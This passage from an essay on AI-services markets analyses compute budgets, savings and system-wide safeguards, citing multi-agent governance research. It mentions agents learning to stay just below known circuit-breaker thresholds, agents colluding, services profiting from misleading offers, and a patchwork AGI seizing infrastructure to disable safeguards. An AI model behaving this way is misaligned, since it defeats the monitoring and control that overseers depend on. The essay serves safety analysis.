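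This weakens the claim that the two plans are identical, but it doesn't show that the market's plan is safer. When the three services took compute in order of arrival, they gained 64 instead of 76 but still used all 12 units. A lender's services could likewise miss the most profitable plan and still choose one that ruins many borrowers.

Some gaps may also close because somebody can profit from closing them. *Why Not Subagents?*, by John Wentworth and a co-author, gives the example of two friends, John and David, who share a pizza and accept a swap only if both prefer it. Both like pepperoni more than mushroom, but David likes anchovy best and John likes it least. If they have mushroom, John vetoes a swap to anchovy, and if they have anchovy, David vetoes a swap to pepperoni.

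The two agents can do better by agreeing in advance that each will sometimes give up its veto. With the right probabilities, they have anchovy as often as before, pepperoni more often and mushroom less often. The pair can keep gaining from such contracts until it acts like a single agent with consistent preferences. An outsider could arrange the contract in return for a share of the gain.

The essay presents its argument as informal. It assumes that the friends share beliefs about future offers and look ahead when they sign the contract, although they consider only the current swap when they trade. A service concerned only with its present task would have no reason to sign, but its owner might.

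In *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*, one speaker says competition eliminates systems that others can drain of resources, but creates no similar pressure against path dependence, where the result depends on the order of earlier trades. The other replies that a path-dependent system misses out on gains. For AI services, much depends on whether those gains exceed the cost of negotiating and enforcing the contracts needed to capture them.

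Another reply is that no component of the market has a model of the whole. That makes some dangers less likely, because deceiving an overseer or preparing for a shutdown takes foresight. But no component needed such a model to reach the split of 6, 4 and 2, and the lender's services wouldn't need one to find the most profitable borrowers. Without one, no component can notice that the combined plan is harmful, whereas an orchestrator that has the whole plan could at least refuse to carry it out.

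### Where the limit lies

In the three-service example, the limit on the whole system is the 12 units of compute. Suppose the company adds a second copy of each service. The price rises from 4 to 6. Each copy of service 1 then takes 4 units, each copy of service 2 takes 2, and each copy of service 3 takes none, so total use is still 12.

The services' own limits are much looser. Even if compute were free, the original three would stop at 24 units, and two copies of each would stop at 48. A service with an open-ended task, such as earning as much as possible, might never stop.

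Even a firm cap on compute limits the system's effects only roughly. If better software halves the compute each task needs, 12 units can do what used to take 24. A service with access to a bank account may also be able to do serious damage with little compute.

The price also indicates how much the company gives up by keeping the cap. One more unit is worth nearly 4 with the original services and nearly 6 after the company adds the copies. As the company adds useful services, it has a stronger reason to raise the cap, which is the only limit on all of them. Competition would add to that pressure, as it does in Critch's story of the production web.

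### When services keep their earnings

Suppose the three services can also buy compute from an outside supplier at 3 per unit. They now use 7, 5 and 3 units, or 15 in total, so their limit is the money they can spend rather than the company's 12 units. The system is still bounded if the owner grants a fixed sum for each job, but if the services keep what they earn, the limit can grow with every job.

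For example, a service might start with a budget of 12, pay 1 per unit, and earn back 10 percent more than it spends on each job. If its owner collects the balance after every job and issues a new budget of 12, the service uses 12 units each time. If the service keeps the balance and spends all of it, it can buy 13.2 units for the second job and about 1,280 for the fiftieth. Demand for its work would probably run out before then, but its budget would no longer limit how much it buys.

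Saved earnings can change what the system pursues even if total capacity stays at 12 units. In the example of the two owners, the budgets were 30 and 10. If the richer owner's services earn 10 percent per job and save it, while the poorer owner's budget doesn't change, the budgets after 20 jobs are about 202 and 10. The richer owner then gets 11.4 of the 12 units. In Negishi's terms, the richer owner's weight has risen from three times the other's to about 20 times.

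Wealth connects jobs that were meant to be separate. Each job may run on a fresh copy of the model with no notes from earlier jobs, but the service's balance carries over, so a service that profits from a misleading offer in one job can outbid honest competitors for a later one. Selection can strengthen this effect, as in *Economy of Minds*, which copied its richest agents and removed bankrupt ones. If developers also train a service to maximize its balance over many jobs, they reward it for sacrificing the present task to later gains, and its task is no longer bounded in time.

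Letting services save rewards good work and helps them prepare for expensive jobs, whereas a budget about to expire encourages waste. A company could get some of these benefits without allowing savings by basing each service's next grant on a record of its performance. A good record would then work rather like wealth, except that a service couldn't spend it on outside capacity.

### Designing the budget

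How well a budget limits a system depends on who issues it, whether unspent money expires, who can raise the cap and what ends the work.

| Design | Who issues budgets | Do balances expire? | Who can raise the cap | What ends the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A grant for each job | The client | Yes, with the job | The client | Delivery or an empty budget |
| A company currency that services can save | The company | No | The company | A decision by the company |
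| Earned money, fixed capacity | Customers and other services | No | The owner of the machines | Bankruptcy |
| Earned money, outside capacity for sale | Customers and other services | No | Any service that can pay | Bankruptcy |

A grant for each job comes closest to what Drexler meant by bounded resources and bounded time. Services can get around this limit if they can create new jobs that come with new grants. Spawn avoided this by having programs use their own money to fund the smaller programs they started. The person who approves larger grants also has to be independent of the services that request them.

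Bankruptcy is a poor way to end dangerous work because it removes only services that lose money. The lender's services would continue as long as borrowers kept paying.

A separate currency helps only if services can't freely exchange it for outside resources. If a service can sell its tokens for dollars and rent processors elsewhere, the market's cap on compute no longer limits it. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev and colleagues point out that a completely sealed agent economy would be useless, so its currency has to connect with existing markets. They want regulators to control that exchange.

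### Safeguards for the whole system

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) accept in *Distributional AGI Safety* that a network of limited agents could do the full range of tasks people can do, even though none of the agents could do so alone. They call such a network a patchwork AGI. For example, one agent might find company filings, another extract the figures and a third analyse them, while an orchestrator writes the report. The network could emerge gradually or after somebody introduces a better orchestrator. It could also emerge without an orchestrator, if agents buy the skills they lack from each other. People might not recognize it immediately.

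They propose four layers of protection: rules built into the market, safety standards for each agent, continuous monitoring, and outside regulation. Several of the rules limit the system as a whole. Circuit breakers would slow or stop trading after a sudden rise in transactions, and quotas would apply if one group of agents took too much compute or created new agents too quickly. Agents would also pay for harm to others. An agent that filled a shared database with text that was 95 percent redundant would pay a high fee, because such text makes searches slower and less accurate for everybody.

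Aiersilan and Savitt (2026), in *Soft-Label Governance for Distributional Safety in Multi-Agent Systems*, simulated some of these measures. They define toxicity as the average estimated probability that an accepted interaction is harmful. When agents paid nothing for expected harm, total welfare was 262 and toxicity was 0.315. When they paid the full amount, welfare fell to −67 and toxicity stayed the same. The agents followed fixed scripts, so the charge lowered their payoffs without changing their behavior. In a companion experiment that also adjusted the standard for accepting interactions, toxicity fell by 34 percent and welfare recovered strongly, which suggests that a charge reduces harm only if someone can respond to it.

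The paper also reports that strict rules lowered welfare by 40 percent without reducing toxicity. But this is a poor test of the rules, because the strictly governed group included an adversarial agent and the baseline group didn't. Another experiment changed only the toxicity level at which a circuit breaker froze an agent. Lowering this threshold from 0.80 to 0.35 reduced toxicity from 0.327 to 0.300 and cut welfare by 26 percent. Lowering it to 0.20 reduced welfare much further and raised toxicity to 0.335. The threshold can therefore matter as much as having a circuit breaker at all.

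Agents can also learn to stay just below a known threshold, and one group in these simulations was designed to do so. Tomašev and colleagues expect this behavior and recommend keeping some triggers secret.

In *Institutional AI*, Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) doubt that training and written instructions are enough, because agents that seem well aligned on their own can drift into collusion when they interact repeatedly. They want to change the agents' incentives with a "governance graph" that specifies who may act, what others can observe, which actions bring rewards or penalties, and how to record and review evidence. Aiersilan and Savitt cite experiments in which fixed enforcement of this kind reduced collusion substantially more than written instructions alone.

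*From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) says that rigorous certification may make an agent slower and more expensive than less regulated competitors. Tomašev and colleagues hope that certified agents can charge higher prices, which requires customers to value the certificate. They also suggest small taxes on transactions between agents to discourage spam. But Hanson's *How Lumpy AI Services?* says that taxing exchanges between firms but not within them encourages firms to grow, so a tax on trade between services could encourage owners to merge them into the large, general systems that Drexler wanted to avoid.

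Somebody has to enforce all these rules. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that powerful people, or a patchwork AGI itself, could take control of the central infrastructure and disable the safeguards or turn them into weapons.

### What overseers can learn from prices

Prices show human overseers how scarce compute is, and payment records show which services bought it. If the price of compute rises from 4 to 6 while capacity stays the same, demand has grown, even if nobody has reported a new project. Overseers can also slow the system without understanding its work. If they cut capacity from 12 units to 6, the price rises to 6 and the three services use 4, 2 and 0 units.

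A budget cut falls first on the service with the lowest marginal value. If that service does the safety testing, the testing stops while the other work continues. To prevent this, overseers would need to give testing its own protected budget, and they would have to know which service does it.

Investigators can learn little from prices about why a service acted or who is responsible for the result. Tomašev and colleagues describe this as a "problem of many hands", in which many agents contribute to a harm and none is fully responsible. They want tamper-proof records of agents' main decisions, and logs of the instructions agents received and the tools they used, so that investigators can trace a harm to its source. They also argue that a network may be easier to govern than a single AGI, because regulators can observe transactions between agents more easily than reasoning inside one model.

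That advantage depends on the harm being visible in the transactions. The lender's records would show one service buying a list of names at the market price and another paying for a well-written letter. An overseer who checked each payment might find nothing unusual. To discover that the plan traps people in debt, somebody would have to look at the list, the letter and the loan terms together and ask what happens to the borrowers.
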